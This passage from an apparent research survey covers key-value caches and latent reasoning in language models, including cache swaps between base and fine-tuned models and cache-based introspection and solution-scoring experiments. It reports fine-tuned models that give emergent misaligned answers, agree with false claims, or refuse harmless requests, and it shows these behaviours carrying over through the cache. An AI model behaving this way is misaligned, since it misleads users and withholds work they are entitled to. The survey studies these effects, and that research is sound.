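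1. The most likely whole number at the third latent vector is 17. The method searches for calculations that give 17, using numbers from the question and from the latent vectors. It finds 22 − 5 and also 5 + 22 − 10.
2. It changes one number in the question and runs the model again. When 5 becomes 6, the first calculation predicts 16 and the second predicts 18. The decoded number is 16, so the second calculation fails this test.
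3. It tests each remaining calculation up to three times. Here 22 − 5 passes all three tests.
4. It does the same at later positions and finds 22 + 17 = 39 at the fifth latent vector and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer. It then works backwards from the answer to connect the steps.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied this method to CODI and to Coconut, an older method that gradually replaces written steps with latent vectors during training. For GPT-2 trained with Coconut, they verified a complete reasoning trace for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. For wrong answers, the share was up to 62 percentage points lower. They suggest that the model skips steps when it fails, and that a missing trace could therefore indicate a wrong answer.

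Their summary, that a trace can be verified for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, doesn't fit every model. For Llama 3.2 1B trained with Coconut, the share of correct answers with a verifiable trace was up to 49 points lower, which puts it below half. The 460 test problems also used only distinct, single-token numbers.

Part of the gap between right and wrong answers may come from problem length. In a separate search for the known solutions, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found one in 85% of the two-step problems that GPT-2 with CODI solved correctly, but in only 20% of the five-step ones. Longer problems are presumably also harder, so wrong answers would have fewer readable traces even if the model made its mistake somewhere else. Known solutions also appeared in 24 to 36% of wrong answers, though an incorrect calculation was usually more strongly represented.

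The tests show that the number at a latent vector depends on the right quantities, which a single logit-lens reading can't show. But because they change the question rather than intervening on the model's internal state, they don't show that the answer depends on that number. The patches by Cywinski and colleagues remain better evidence for that.

### Shortcuts in place of steps

On some tasks, models need almost none of their latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the closing marker early and measured how many latent steps a model needed before it gave the same answer as with all six. On GSM8K, the two models trained with CODI needed 31% and 44% of their steps on average. On two sets of logic puzzles (for example, deciding whether Max is wooden from a list of rules about invented creatures), no latent model needed more than 3%. Models that reasoned in words needed 46 to 92% of their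 written steps on the same puzzles.

Earlier work attributed Coconut's success on these puzzles to a parallel search in the latent vectors. The model may still do some searching while it reads the prompt, but it evidently doesn't need the vectors to answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) argues more generally that models may not need latent vectors, since they can also answer from the prompt or the cache.

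Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, looked for shortcuts in a task that seems to require every step. They trained a three-layer transformer with CODI to start from a number and repeatedly multiply by the next input and add 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50:

s_1 = x_1,  s_t = s_(t−1) × x_t + 1 (mod 50)

With the inputs 4, 9 and 6, the intermediate result is 4 × 9 + 1 = 37, and the answer is 23, the remainder of 37 × 6 + 1 = 223. Liang and Pan call this a two-hop problem.

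Using the logit lens, Liang and Pan found the intermediate result (37 in the example) at all six latent positions. With a probe, they couldn't recover the last input (6) at those positions, but they could at the closing marker and at the token before the answer, which both attended directly to that input in the prompt. Patching confirmed that the last input reached the answer without passing through the latent positions. When they changed the last input, restoring the original residual vectors at the latent positions repaired no answers, while restoring the vector at the token before the answer, after the second layer, repaired all of them.

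When they changed the second input instead, restoring the vector at the opening marker after the second layer repaired every answer. Restoring the first latent position repaired about 80% and restoring the second about 70% in the earlier layers, but restoring later positions repaired none. The model had therefore computed 37 at the opening marker, before any latent step. The later positions held a readable copy, but restoring it wasn't enough to correct the answer.

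With three hops, both intermediate results appeared in the latent vectors. With four or more hops, including 31, only the last one or two did. Allowing the model up to 20 latent steps didn't help. Cywinski and colleagues' problems have two intermediate results, which is within the range where Liang and Pan also found complete steps. The decline in recovered solutions for longer math problems is consistent with this pattern.

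Liang and Pan attribute the missing steps to the arithmetic. If an input shares a factor with 50, different earlier results can lead to the same next one. Multiplying by 10, for example, turns both 3 and 8 into 30 (since 80 leaves a remainder of 30 when divided by 50), so the model no longer needs to store which it was. This never happens with a prime number in place of 50, so all the earlier results matter. CODI's accuracy was 44.0% with 50 and 91.1% with 48, but only 8.7% with the prime 41, where a model with written reasoning reached 100%. The intermediate results also disappeared from the latent vectors.

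The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Fewer of the possible inputs erase information with 45 than with 50 (45% compared with 59%), yet CODI did better with 45, at 67.1%. Training may also be difficult for some numbers, since even the model with written reasoning scored only 28.7% with the prime 43. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), published five months later, still describes compression and shortcuts in latent reasoning as unexplained.

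### Training the latent steps to match a cache

CODI compares student and teacher at only one token, which leaves the model free to use its latent steps or ignore them. Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues (2025), in *KAVA*, added a target for the latent steps themselves, taken from the cache. Their method, KaVa, has the teacher process a written solution and then shortens the resulting cache to as many entries as there are latent steps. It keeps entries that the answer tokens attend to and that aren't too similar to others, using a version of the R-KV rule for deleting entries. Training then pulls the student's keys and values towards this shortened cache:

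L_KV = (1/2M) × (‖K_teacher − K_student‖ + ‖V_teacher − V_student‖)

Here M is the number of latent steps, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute or squared differences. Each head in each layer selects its own entries, so the target for one latent position may combine keys and values from several words.

A KaVa model updates all 24 of its latent vectors together in three passes, a technique from an earlier method called PCCoT. The comparison with PCCoT therefore shows most directly what the cache target contributes. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K after training on solutions written either as bare equations or in full sentences.

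| Method | Llama 1B, equations | Llama 1B, sentences | Llama 3B, equations | Llama 3B, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 61.6% | 53.2% | 73.2% | 68.4% |
| KaVa | 56.5% | 55.7% | 65.7% | 60.0% |
| PCCoT | 53.4% | 50.7% | 54.7% | 47.6% |
| CODI | 55.6% | 49.7% | 61.0% | 55.9% |
| Direct answer | 30.9% | 33.1% | 41.7% | 41.7% |

The cache target added 3 to 5 points in the smaller model and 11 to 12 in the larger one. The gains in the larger model may partly reflect better tuning, since Kuzina and colleagues adjusted more settings for KaVa than for the other methods there. The figures for direct answers come from separately trained models, so comparing against them has the weakness that Cywinski and colleagues pointed out for CODI.

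The logit lens results depended heavily on the form of the training solutions. In one example, Mrs. Taylor buys two televisions for $650 each at a 25% discount. In the model trained on equations, the first six latent vectors decoded to "650", "*", "2", "=", "130" and "0", which is almost exactly the teacher's first equation. The second-ranked token was "2" for the first vector and "650" for the third, so the model seems to have represented 650 × 2 and 2 × 650 at once. Only fragments of the next equation could be decoded, with its result, 325, as the second-ranked token at the 15th vector.

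The model trained on sentences also gave the right answer, $975, but its latent vectors decoded to words such as "total" and "of" and a long row of dollar signs. Kuzina and colleagues suspect that shortening the cache causes this. The equations average about 25 tokens, so 24 latent positions can hold nearly all their entries in order. The sentences average over 60 tokens, so a latent position has to match a mixture of entries from different words.

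If so, much of the readability in these experiments depends on the training solutions being short and regular, and an unreadable vector may still hold the $1,300 that the calculation needs. Patching could test this by swapping latent entries between problems with different totals, which doesn't require readable vectors. Kuzina and colleagues only decoded the vectors and compared the latent keys and values with the teacher's.

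## When the text is the same but the cache differs

In most patching experiments, the donor and target prompts differ by at least a word or a number. Two experiments from 2026 keep every word the same and change only the stored states. In the first, another version of the model fills the cache. In the second, researchers add a concept to the model's internal state while it fills the cache. Any effect on the output must therefore come through the stored states.

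### Exchanging caches between two versions of a model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to answer every question in German. The fine-tuned model might process an English prompt as before and only choose different words when it writes, or it might process the prompt differently, so that the cache already contains something that leads to a German answer. Loos and Eberle tested this by having one version of the model, original or fine-tuned, fill the cache and the other write the answer.

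They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction. Each weight matrix W becomes W + cBA, where c is a constant and the narrow matrices B and A together contain far fewer numbers than W. Removing the correction restores the base model. Both versions store keys and values of the same size for the same tokens, so either version can use the other's cache.

Loos and Eberle trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 12 tasks of three kinds, with a separate fine-tuned model for each task.

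| Kind of task | What the model learns to do |
|---|---|
| Conventions | Answer in German; write in lower case; refuse harmless requests; reason step by step when the prompt asks for only a number |
| Dispositions | Agree with false claims (sycophancy); give misaligned answers (three versions) |
| Capabilities | Extract shipping records in a house format (JSON); convert requests into trees of labelled parts (semantic parsing); transcribe Georgian or Hungarian words into phonemes |

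The misaligned answers are an example of emergent misalignment. The training data contain only bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports, but the model also starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

The researchers exchanged caches in both directions and to three extents.

| Extent | Entries from the donor | First token the target processes with its own weights |
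|---|---|---|
| Prompt without its last token | All earlier prompt tokens | The last prompt token |
| Whole prompt | All prompt tokens | The last prompt token, but only to choose the first answer token |
| Everything | All prompt and answer tokens | The same, and then each answer token to choose the next |

Even at the largest extent, the target generates every token, because the donor's entry for a token replaces the target's own entry only after the target has generated the next token.

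### Which behaviours move with the cache

When the base version of Qwen2.5 continued from the cache of a model fine-tuned for German, it answered 78 to 97% of English instructions in German, depending on the learning rate used in training. This happened even at the smallest extent. The fine-tuned model stopped answering in German when it continued from the base model's cache. Most other conventions also transferred with the cache, although the base model wrote in lower case only about 48% of the time.

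Much of the emergent misalignment also transferred to the base model. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, compared with 0% for the base model. With the fine-tuned model's cache at the largest extent, the base model's rate was 4.8%, or two thirds of the full effect. This fraction is uncertain because both rates are low and another language model judged the answers.

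The capabilities depended mostly on the weights rather than the cache. The fine-tuned models' caches did not enable the base models to parse requests or extract records, and only partly helped them with phonemes. The fine-tuned models largely kept these abilities when they continued from a base model's prompt cache.

Loos and Eberle summarise the two directions in the table below. Its rows show whether the fine-tuned model's cache is enough to produce the behaviour in the base model, and its columns show whether the fine-tuned model relies on that cache.

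| | Relied upon | Not relied upon |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | German, refusal, lower case, misalignment, sycophancy, step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| Not sufficient | Misalignment in the Qwen models at the smallest extent | JSON, semantic parsing, both phoneme tasks |

Behaviours in the top left cell depend on the cache, and those in the bottom right depend on the weights during writing. Either one is enough to produce the behaviours in the top right, while those in the bottom left need both. Llama's step-by-step reasoning is a weak example of the top right, because its base model already reasoned this way at a noticeable rate.

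The table simplifies some results. Sycophancy changed mainly at the larger extents. JSON extraction and semantic parsing still worked with a base-model cache for the prompt, but got worse when the base model also supplied the entries for the answer. In semantic parsing, 17 to 41% of answers then fell into repetition loops, such as the same label written over and over. Such loops were rare in the other tasks. Part of the drop in semantic parsing therefore reflects a general failure to generate text, and isn't evidence that the ability was in the cache.

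Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can act like a learned steering signal in the prompt's cache entries, which activates something the base model can already do. This fits the conventions, since a base model will answer in German if the prompt asks it to. It also fits the failure of semantic parsing, which uses 117 intents and 77 slot labels that appear only in the training data. A cache can carry new abilities if researchers train it to do so. In other work that Loos and Eberle cite, trained cache entries matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, whereas their own result concerns what ordinary fine-tuning stores in the cache.

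### A few shared tokens

To find the entries responsible, Loos and Eberle extended the donor's part of the cache one token at a time. After each extension, they compared the target's predictions over a fixed answer with those of the two unpatched models. Let D_base(k) and D_ft(k) be the average KL divergences from the base and fine-tuned models when the first k entries come from the donor. The score is

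s(k) = D_base(k) / (D_base(k) + D_ft(k))

The score is 0 when the predictions match the base model's and 1 when they match the fine-tuned model's. If the predictions diverge by 0.3 from the base model's and by 0.1 from the fine-tuned model's, the score is 0.75. It is also 0.75 if the divergences are 3 and 1, even though the predictions are then far from both models', so the score can't replace counting actual answers.

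The score rose in a few jumps. In Qwen2.5, several behaviours shifted during the default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen", particularly at the tokens for the name and the comma after it. The user's question mostly added little. The chat template, the fixed markers that separate the turns of a conversation, then produced another shift just before the answer. This shift was large for the dispositions, which explains why including one more prompt token made such a difference to misalignment.

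Qwen3.5 has no system prompt by default. In the layers that keep a recurrent state, the researchers exchanged the whole state. For conventions and dispositions, nearly all of the shift occurred at the last template tokens. When the fine-tuned model supplied the cache up to the end of the user's question, the base model still scored only 0.02 to 0.17.

The important tokens were the same in every training example. In Li's prompts, punctuation and instruction tokens after a rule also held conclusions, but those conclusions depended on the case. Under the causal mask, the system prompt's entries can't depend on a later question, so they can contain something like "answer in German", which applies to every question, but not the parse of a particular request. The template tokens after the question can contain either.

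Training penalised errors only at the answer tokens, so the changes at prompt tokens didn't arise from predicting the prompt. They could store information for later use (pre-caching) or be a by-product of using the same weights at every position (circuit sharing), and the exchanges don't show which.

### The learning rate changes the answer

How much of a trained behavior comes from the cache rather than the weights depends on how strongly the model is trained. Loos and Eberle trained Qwen2.5 to answer in German and varied the learning rate, which scales each weight update. The table gives the share of answers in German when the donor supplies every cache entry for the prompt except the last.

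| Training method and learning rate | Fine-tuned model with base cache | Base model with fine-tuned cache |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 0.00001 (used in the main experiments) | about 0% | 78–97% |
| LoRA, 0.0001 | 64% | 78–97% |
| LoRA, 0.0002 | 86% | 78–97% |
| All weights, 0.00002 | 92% | 72% |
| All weights, 0.00003 | 97% | 21% |

The range of 78 to 97% covers all the LoRA learning rates. Answering in German depends on the cache after gentle training, but after stronger training either the cache or the weights alone is enough. At the highest learning rate for full fine-tuning, the cache transfers little of the behaviour, although the fine-tuned model almost always answers in German. The top left cell of the earlier table therefore describes the behaviour under only one training recipe.

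Full fine-tuning resembled LoRA at a learning rate about eight times higher, but its misalignment was closer to the "needs both" cell. At the two smaller extents, the fully fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 5 to 8% of the time. The base model did so at most 1% of the time when given a fine-tuned model's prompt cache, and the fine-tuned models did so at most 2% of the time when given the base model's. So neither the prompt cache nor the weights alone produced most of the effect in these models.

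### The piggyback hypothesis

Jiachen Zhao and co-authors had proposed that emergent misalignment "piggybacks" on the cache to affect answers to questions unlike those in training. According to Loos and Eberle, Zhao's team restored a misaligned model's alignment by replacing its cache entries at all positions before the user's question with the base model's. The same replacement made a model trained to give terse answers write long ones again. Zhao's team also reduced the unwanted generalisation by penalising changes to the keys and values at template positions during training.

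Both papers trace the behaviour to tokens that conversations share, but not to entirely the same positions. Zhao and co-authors removed misalignment by replacing only the cache entries before the question. In Loos and Eberle's experiments, the tokens just before the answer contributed much of the shift in dispositions, and nearly all of it in Qwen3.5, so a patch that stopped before the question would probably do little in that model. Zhao and co-authors also moved entries only from the base model to the fine-tuned one. This shows that misalignment depends on the cache, but not that the cache can produce it in a base model.

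*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, may help explain why the positions differ. They fine-tuned models under various system prompts and measured how far each behaviour spread to other prompts. They then replaced the residual vectors at selected tokens with the base model's, one layer at a time. Behaviours that stayed with their training prompt depended more on the system-prompt tokens, while those that spread widely depended more on the tokens that open the assistant's turn. For example, a model trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" also did so under many other prompts, and this behaviour depended mainly on the tokens that open the assistant's turn.

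Emergent misalignment spreads widely by definition, so its dependence on the last template tokens fits this pattern. But replacing the residual vector at the last of those tokens can also change the answer directly, whereas Loos and Eberle changed only what later tokens attend to.

### Layers, keys and larger models

Loos and Eberle exchanged keys and values together in every layer, so their results don't show which layers or which of the two vectors matter. They cite a study by Lin and co-authors in which instruction-tuned models continued from base-model caches. Most of the models became more harmful, and the reused values mattered more than the reused keys.

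In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B play a terse nurse, but replaced some layers of its cache with those from a run in which it played an anxious programming student. Replacing layers 9 to 20 produced 15.5 of the student's typical phrases per 100 words. Replacing layers 1 to 8 produced essentially none, and replacing layers 21 to 31 produced 10.5, but in very repetitive text. The evidence is thin because the experiment used only one pair of personas, one question and ten short answers per condition. The student run had also generated its own answer, so the replacement cache came from different text. In a control with identical answer tokens, the model's internal state still shifted towards the student, but the control didn't test whether its wording would shift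 too.

In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) studied much larger models to find out whether a service could keep its stored caches after updating a model. In their test, the prompt contains a long list of records and an instruction to return only the value for a given key. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which has no instruction training, typically repeated the question and scored 0%. When it continued from the cache of its instruction-trained successor, it scored 91.15% with a list of about 2,000 tokens. The base model could evidently find the value, and the other model's cache led it to give the value in the required form.

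A model's response habits don't always carry over to another model that continues from its cache. Qwen3-30B-A3B also scored 0%, because it began by writing out its thoughts and the test allowed only eight tokens. Its updated version, continuing from the same cache, mostly answered directly. With lists of 512 tokens, it scored 80.21% from that cache and 87.50% from its own. The updated model processed the question itself, so the cache entries for the question were its own. If the tokens just before the answer determine how a response begins, those entries would explain why the older model's habit disappeared.

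The swap did more damage on longer lists. At 32,000 tokens, the updated Qwen model lost 78.30% of the answers it had got right with its own cache. Two larger and more accurate models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, lost only 4.22% and 0.53% when they continued from their predecessors' caches. Retrieval can therefore survive a swap, but success with one pair of models doesn't guarantee success with another.

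### Adding a concept to a cached turn

The second experiment uses one model throughout and changes what the model stores while reading. It builds on *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Anthropic's Jack Lindsey added vectors for concepts to the internal states of Claude models and asked whether they detected an "injected thought". The models sometimes detected it and named the concept.

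In February 2026, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, adapted this test to the cache. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers. They proceeded as follows:

1. They obtained a vector for a concept, such as cats, from the difference between the model's states when a prompt asks it to talk about cats and when a prompt asks it to talk about anything.
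2. They added the vector in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a fixed first turn. This turn described the experiment and ended with an almost empty reply that the researchers had written.
3. They stopped adding the vector but kept the cache.
4. They asked whether the model detected an injected thought, supplied the opening words "The answer is", and measured the probability of "yes" as the next word.

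The visible conversation is the same with and without the injection. The model generated none of the earlier text, so it can't infer the concept from its own words, and the injection is off while it processes the question. Any difference in its answer must come from the cached keys and values of the first turn.

By default, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document to the first turn that explains how the cache passes information forward and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only 0.8% without one, so detection increased far more than false positives did. These figures are probabilities of one word, averaged over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector, not counts of written answers.

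The document is part of the first turn, so the injection alters its entries too, and a longer turn gives later tokens more altered entries to read. The extra length does not fully explain the 70% accuracy with the document, because meaningless filler text of the same length gave at most 57%. Accuracy here is the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so guessing gives 50%.

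### Which concept, and in which layers

To test whether the cache revealed which concept they had added, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and asked for the number. They measured how much the prediction j reveals about the injected concept i:

I = sum over all i and j of P(i, j) log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

This mutual information is zero if the predictions are unrelated to the injection and log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, if they are always right. In a logit-lens reading at layer 62, it was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it. The best of the 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, or 52% of the maximum.

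The model identified some concepts much better than others. With the document, it gave "programming" a probability of 99.7% when that was the injected concept, but also 43.0% on average across all injections. For "love", the probabilities were 38.9% and 4.8%, a larger relative increase. Cats and bread received less than 1% even when they were injected. Averaged over all nine concepts, the correct one received about 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. The cache therefore contained information about the injected concept, but the model could use it for only some concepts.

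The logit lens also showed that an injection changed the score for "yes" only from around layer 48, several layers above the last injected one. The difference peaked at about layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% with an injection. That probability fell sharply in the last two or three layers, as did the information about which concept had been injected.

The fall could mean that the last layers suppress a correct report. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found a possible mechanism in Gemma3-27B, where some features promote a default "no" and other features that respond to injections weaken them. Removing a direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues haven't tested whether Qwen works the same way. The last layers may also just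 be combining a middle layer's high score for "yes" with other influences.

### Other reasons for a "yes"

Because an injection might simply push the model towards "yes" or make it less certain, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked control questions after the same injections. Answers to obvious questions, such as whether humans need oxygen, shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, while answers to debatable ones, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, shifted by up to 8.0 points.

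The obvious questions are a weaker control than they seem, because a moderate push hardly changes a probability close to 0% or 100%. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 82. The same factor would raise a probability of 0.001% to only 0.08%, but would raise 50% to 99%. The debatable questions are therefore stronger evidence against a uniform push towards "yes", provided that the model was undecided on each one, not just on average.

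Injections also shifted the model's answers to four confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids (they don't, though many people think they do). These answers shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they shifted more than the answers about injections did. With the explanatory document, the answer about injections shifted more, by 39.1 points. But an altered cache can evidently affect a factual answer unrelated to the injected concept, at least when the model is unsure.

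Across 16 prompts, random vectors of the same length raised the probability of "yes" by only 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 points for the concept vectors. This rules out the size of the disturbance as the explanation, but the model might still respond to anything meaningful and unexpected in its earlier states.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested that possibility with ordinary injections. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but didn't directly change its internal state. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these prompts as injections, and couldn't reliably tell the two apart even when the researchers offered "manipulation through the text" as a separate answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not include such a condition. Their model was also at least as accurate (84% with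 the document) when they wrongly described the change in the prompt as fine-tuning of its weights, so a "yes" doesn't show that it recognised what had happened.

A general sense that something is unusual can't explain how the model picks the right concept from nine. But picking it doesn't require self-monitoring, because the injected concept may persist in the cache, where later tokens can attend to it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that detecting an injection and naming it are separate processes. In their experiments, models named the concept much less often when the injection stopped before the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their results don't establish self-monitoring, and claim only that the model's responses and internal states carry information about the injection.

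The benefit of the document also varies between models. The table gives accuracy when the prompt correctly describes the injection.

| Model | No document | Explanatory document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

In Llama, the document raised the false-positive rate to 97%. An accuracy of 37.9% then implies that the probability of "yes" was about 73% with an injection, so an actual injection made the model less likely to report one. Even the main Qwen model did better with a different prompt than with the document. Its accuracy reached 84% when the prompt asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and the first turn contained the filler text. That question is easier to answer without monitoring, because a concept that persists in the cache may well be salient.

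Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tried a version of Loos and Eberle's exchange. A fine-tuned model with emergent misalignment filled the cache for the first turn, and the original model then answered the question about an injection. The probability of "yes" rose by only 0.8 points on average, compared with 11.9 points for the debatable control questions, so they don't count this as detection. The fine-tuned model's cache changed the original model's answers, but those answers didn't clearly indicate that another model had produced part of the context.

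## Judging a solution from the cache while it is being written

The experiments in the previous section put something into the cache that the text didn't show, but researchers can also use an unaltered cache to predict whether a model will solve a math problem correctly. To get reliable answers, engineers often have a model write many solutions to one problem, then pick one or take a vote. For this they need to score each solution, preferably before the model finishes writing it. The usual scorer is another model that processes the text from the beginning. Three methods from 2026 use the existing cache instead.

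### The path of the value vectors

In January, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speedup*, proposed KV-CoE, which needs no training. It reduces a solution's cached value vectors to a single number:

1. For each token, it joins the value vectors of all heads in a layer and averages the result over the layers. This gives one vector per token.
2. It measures the distance r_t from each vector to the next and the angle θ_t between them.
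3. It averages the distances and angles over the solution and combines them in one of two ways.

KV-CoE-R = average of (α r_t + β θ_t)

KV-CoE-C = |average of (r_t + i θ_t)|

Here α and β are fixed weights and i is the imaginary unit. KV-CoE-C equals the square root of the sum of the squared average distance and the squared average angle. For example, if three tokens have the vectors (3, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 4), the distances between successive vectors are 4 and 3, and the angles are 0.93 and 0.64 radians. The average distance is 3.5 and the average angle is 0.79, so KV-CoE-C is 3.59.

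KV-CoE adapts an older method, Chain-of-Embedding, which averages the residual vectors over all tokens and follows that average from layer to layer. The table compares the two methods on MATH, the larger set that MATH-500 comes from, and TheoremQA, whose questions require theorems. It gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, and is 50% for guessing.

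| Score | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, TheoremQA | Qwen2-7B, MATH | Qwen2-7B, TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 59.2% | 45.4% | 12.4% | 4.9% |
| Chain-of-Embedding, R | 72.5% | 63.1% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
| Chain-of-Embedding, C | 73.1% | 55.9% | 76.7% | 62.7% |
| KV-CoE-R | 64.4% | 74.7% | 76.9% | 88.9% |
| KV-CoE-C | 64.1% | 74.9% | 84.1% | 83.3% |

The residual vectors did better for Llama on MATH, and the cache did better elsewhere. The table doesn't show whether value vectors are more informative than residual vectors, because the two methods follow their vectors along different paths and Xing and colleagues took the Chain-of-Embedding figures from the original paper, which used the older Llama 3. When they followed the cached vectors from layer to layer in Llama, the AUROC stayed at 63 to 64% on MATH but fell to 48 to 49% on TheoremQA.

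The token-probability figures for Qwen2 are strange. An AUROC of 4.9% means that wrong solutions almost always had a higher probability than right ones. Reversing the score would give 87.6% on MATH and 95.1% on TheoremQA, better than any other method in the table. The right and wrong solutions must therefore have differed in some obvious way, perhaps because many wrong ones repeated themselves. KV-CoE may be detecting the same difference.

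### One token that reads the whole cache

In March, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, trained a model to read its own cache. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes part of a solution and fills the cache as usual.
2. It processes one special token with a LoRA correction switched on. In every layer, this token's query can match the keys of all earlier tokens.
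3. A small network turns the token's last-layer output into a score between 0 and 1.
4. The model switches the correction off and continues writing from the original cache.

For training, Zhuang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem and checked only the final answers. If a solution has T tokens and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the target after token t is

c_t = 0.5 + (y − 0.5) t/T

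Halfway through, the target is 0.75 for every correct solution and 0.25 for every wrong one.

They tested the method on two years of AIME, an American math competition with 30 problems a year. For each problem, they took 128 solutions, discarded the half with the lowest scores and took a weighted vote among the rest.

| Model and AIME year | One solution | Majority of 128 | Best rival scorer | One-Token Verification |
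|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 2024 | 60.3% | 75.4% | 79.1% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, 2025 | 46.7% | 66.5% | 66.8% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, 2024 | 26.3% | 44.2% | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, 2025 | 19.3% | 28.4% | 32.7% | 33.9% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, 2024 | 51.8% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 70.8% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, 2025 | 36.4% | 41.8% | 48.2% | 49.6% |

The scorer leads the best rival by at most 4.2 points, or little more than one problem. Zhuang and colleagues also trained it on each model's own solutions, while the rivals that read text were ready-made models, so the lead may come from that training rather than from the cache.

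The method did less well at picking a single solution, coming first in only 7 of 16 comparisons. When it chose among Qwen3-4B's finished solutions to the 2025 problems, its accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 66.5% for Math-Shepherd, an older scorer that reads text.

One of these comparisons shows that the cache of a partial solution gives some indication of whether the finished solution will be right. Zhuang and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the solutions every 300 tokens until one remained, which took about 2,100 tokens. For Qwen3-4B, the remaining solution was right in 67.0% and 49.0% of cases for the two years, compared with 60.3% and 46.7% for a random solution. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 3.3 and 10.6 points.

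### Scoring each stage of a solution

*KV-PRM* (Kuang, Jin and colleagues, July 2026) applies a similar idea to systems in which one model plays several roles in turn, such as reader, planner, solver and verifier. A process reward model (PRM) scores the work after each stage, and a search procedure continues the most promising attempts. To produce a score, the model processes a single question mark with a LoRA correction switched on, using the cache it filled with the correction off. The score is the probability of "+" when the only options are "+" and "−".

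The training target is roughly the share of continuations from that stage that reached the right answer. Kuang and colleagues estimated it by running 64 searches per training question.

They also trained a text reader with the same data, objective and size of correction. It reprocesses the whole text with the correction active at every token. This reader gives the fairest of the comparisons between cache and text. The table gives accuracy with a tree search, which explores several continuations at each stage.

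| Test and Qwen3 model | One solution | Token probability | Text reader | Cache reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 0.6B | 28.0% | 29.4% | 35.6% | 35.1% |
| MATH, 4B | 54.2% | 63.9% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| MATH, 8B | 56.7% | 61.9% | 68.9% | 69.6% |
| GSM8K, 0.6B | 50.8% | 52.9% | 57.8% | 54.7% |
| GSM8K, 4B | 91.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| GSM8K, 8B | 91.4% | 91.1% | 95.2% | 94.6% |

Across the 40 comparisons in this series, which also covers AIME and other ways of choosing, the cache reader did better in 21, worse in 13 and equally well in 6. On GSM8K it did worse in 7 of 12. Overall, the two are about equally accurate.

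The cache reader is much faster than the text reader. For a text of 4,096 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model, it took 4.6 milliseconds to produce one score, while the text reader took 172. The text reader could narrow the gap by keeping a cache between stages, but it would still process every token once. A smaller text reader also needs less compute, but in a test on MATH solutions written by the 8-billion-parameter model, text readers of all three sizes were less accurate than the cache reader.

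Both groups also compared their methods with a small network that reads only the last-layer residual vector. Zhuang and colleagues' method did better at every number of solutions they tried. KV-PRM did better in all nine comparisons on Llama and Ministral models, by up to 3.8 points. The residual vector already draws on the whole cache, but the model computed it to predict the next word, whereas an extra token can query the cache for signs of a mistake. The extra token also comes with many more trained parameters, so these comparisons don't isolate the benefit of the cache.

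Kuang and colleagues also converted the cache of one model family so that a scorer from another family could use it. With both search methods, average accuracy was 2.1 to 4.6 points lower than with a scorer from the same family, but higher than with token probability. Conversion between families therefore preserves some of the relevant information, which Heo and colleagues had not tested.

### Whether the cache contains more than the text

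Kuang and colleagues claim to prove that the cache contains more information than the text. They assume that each residual vector is a sum of d independent directions, each with a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1. A position then has 3^d possible states, and L positions have 3^(dL). A text of m tokens from a vocabulary of size V has only V^m possible forms, so expressing every state in text requires

m ≥ d L log 3 / log V

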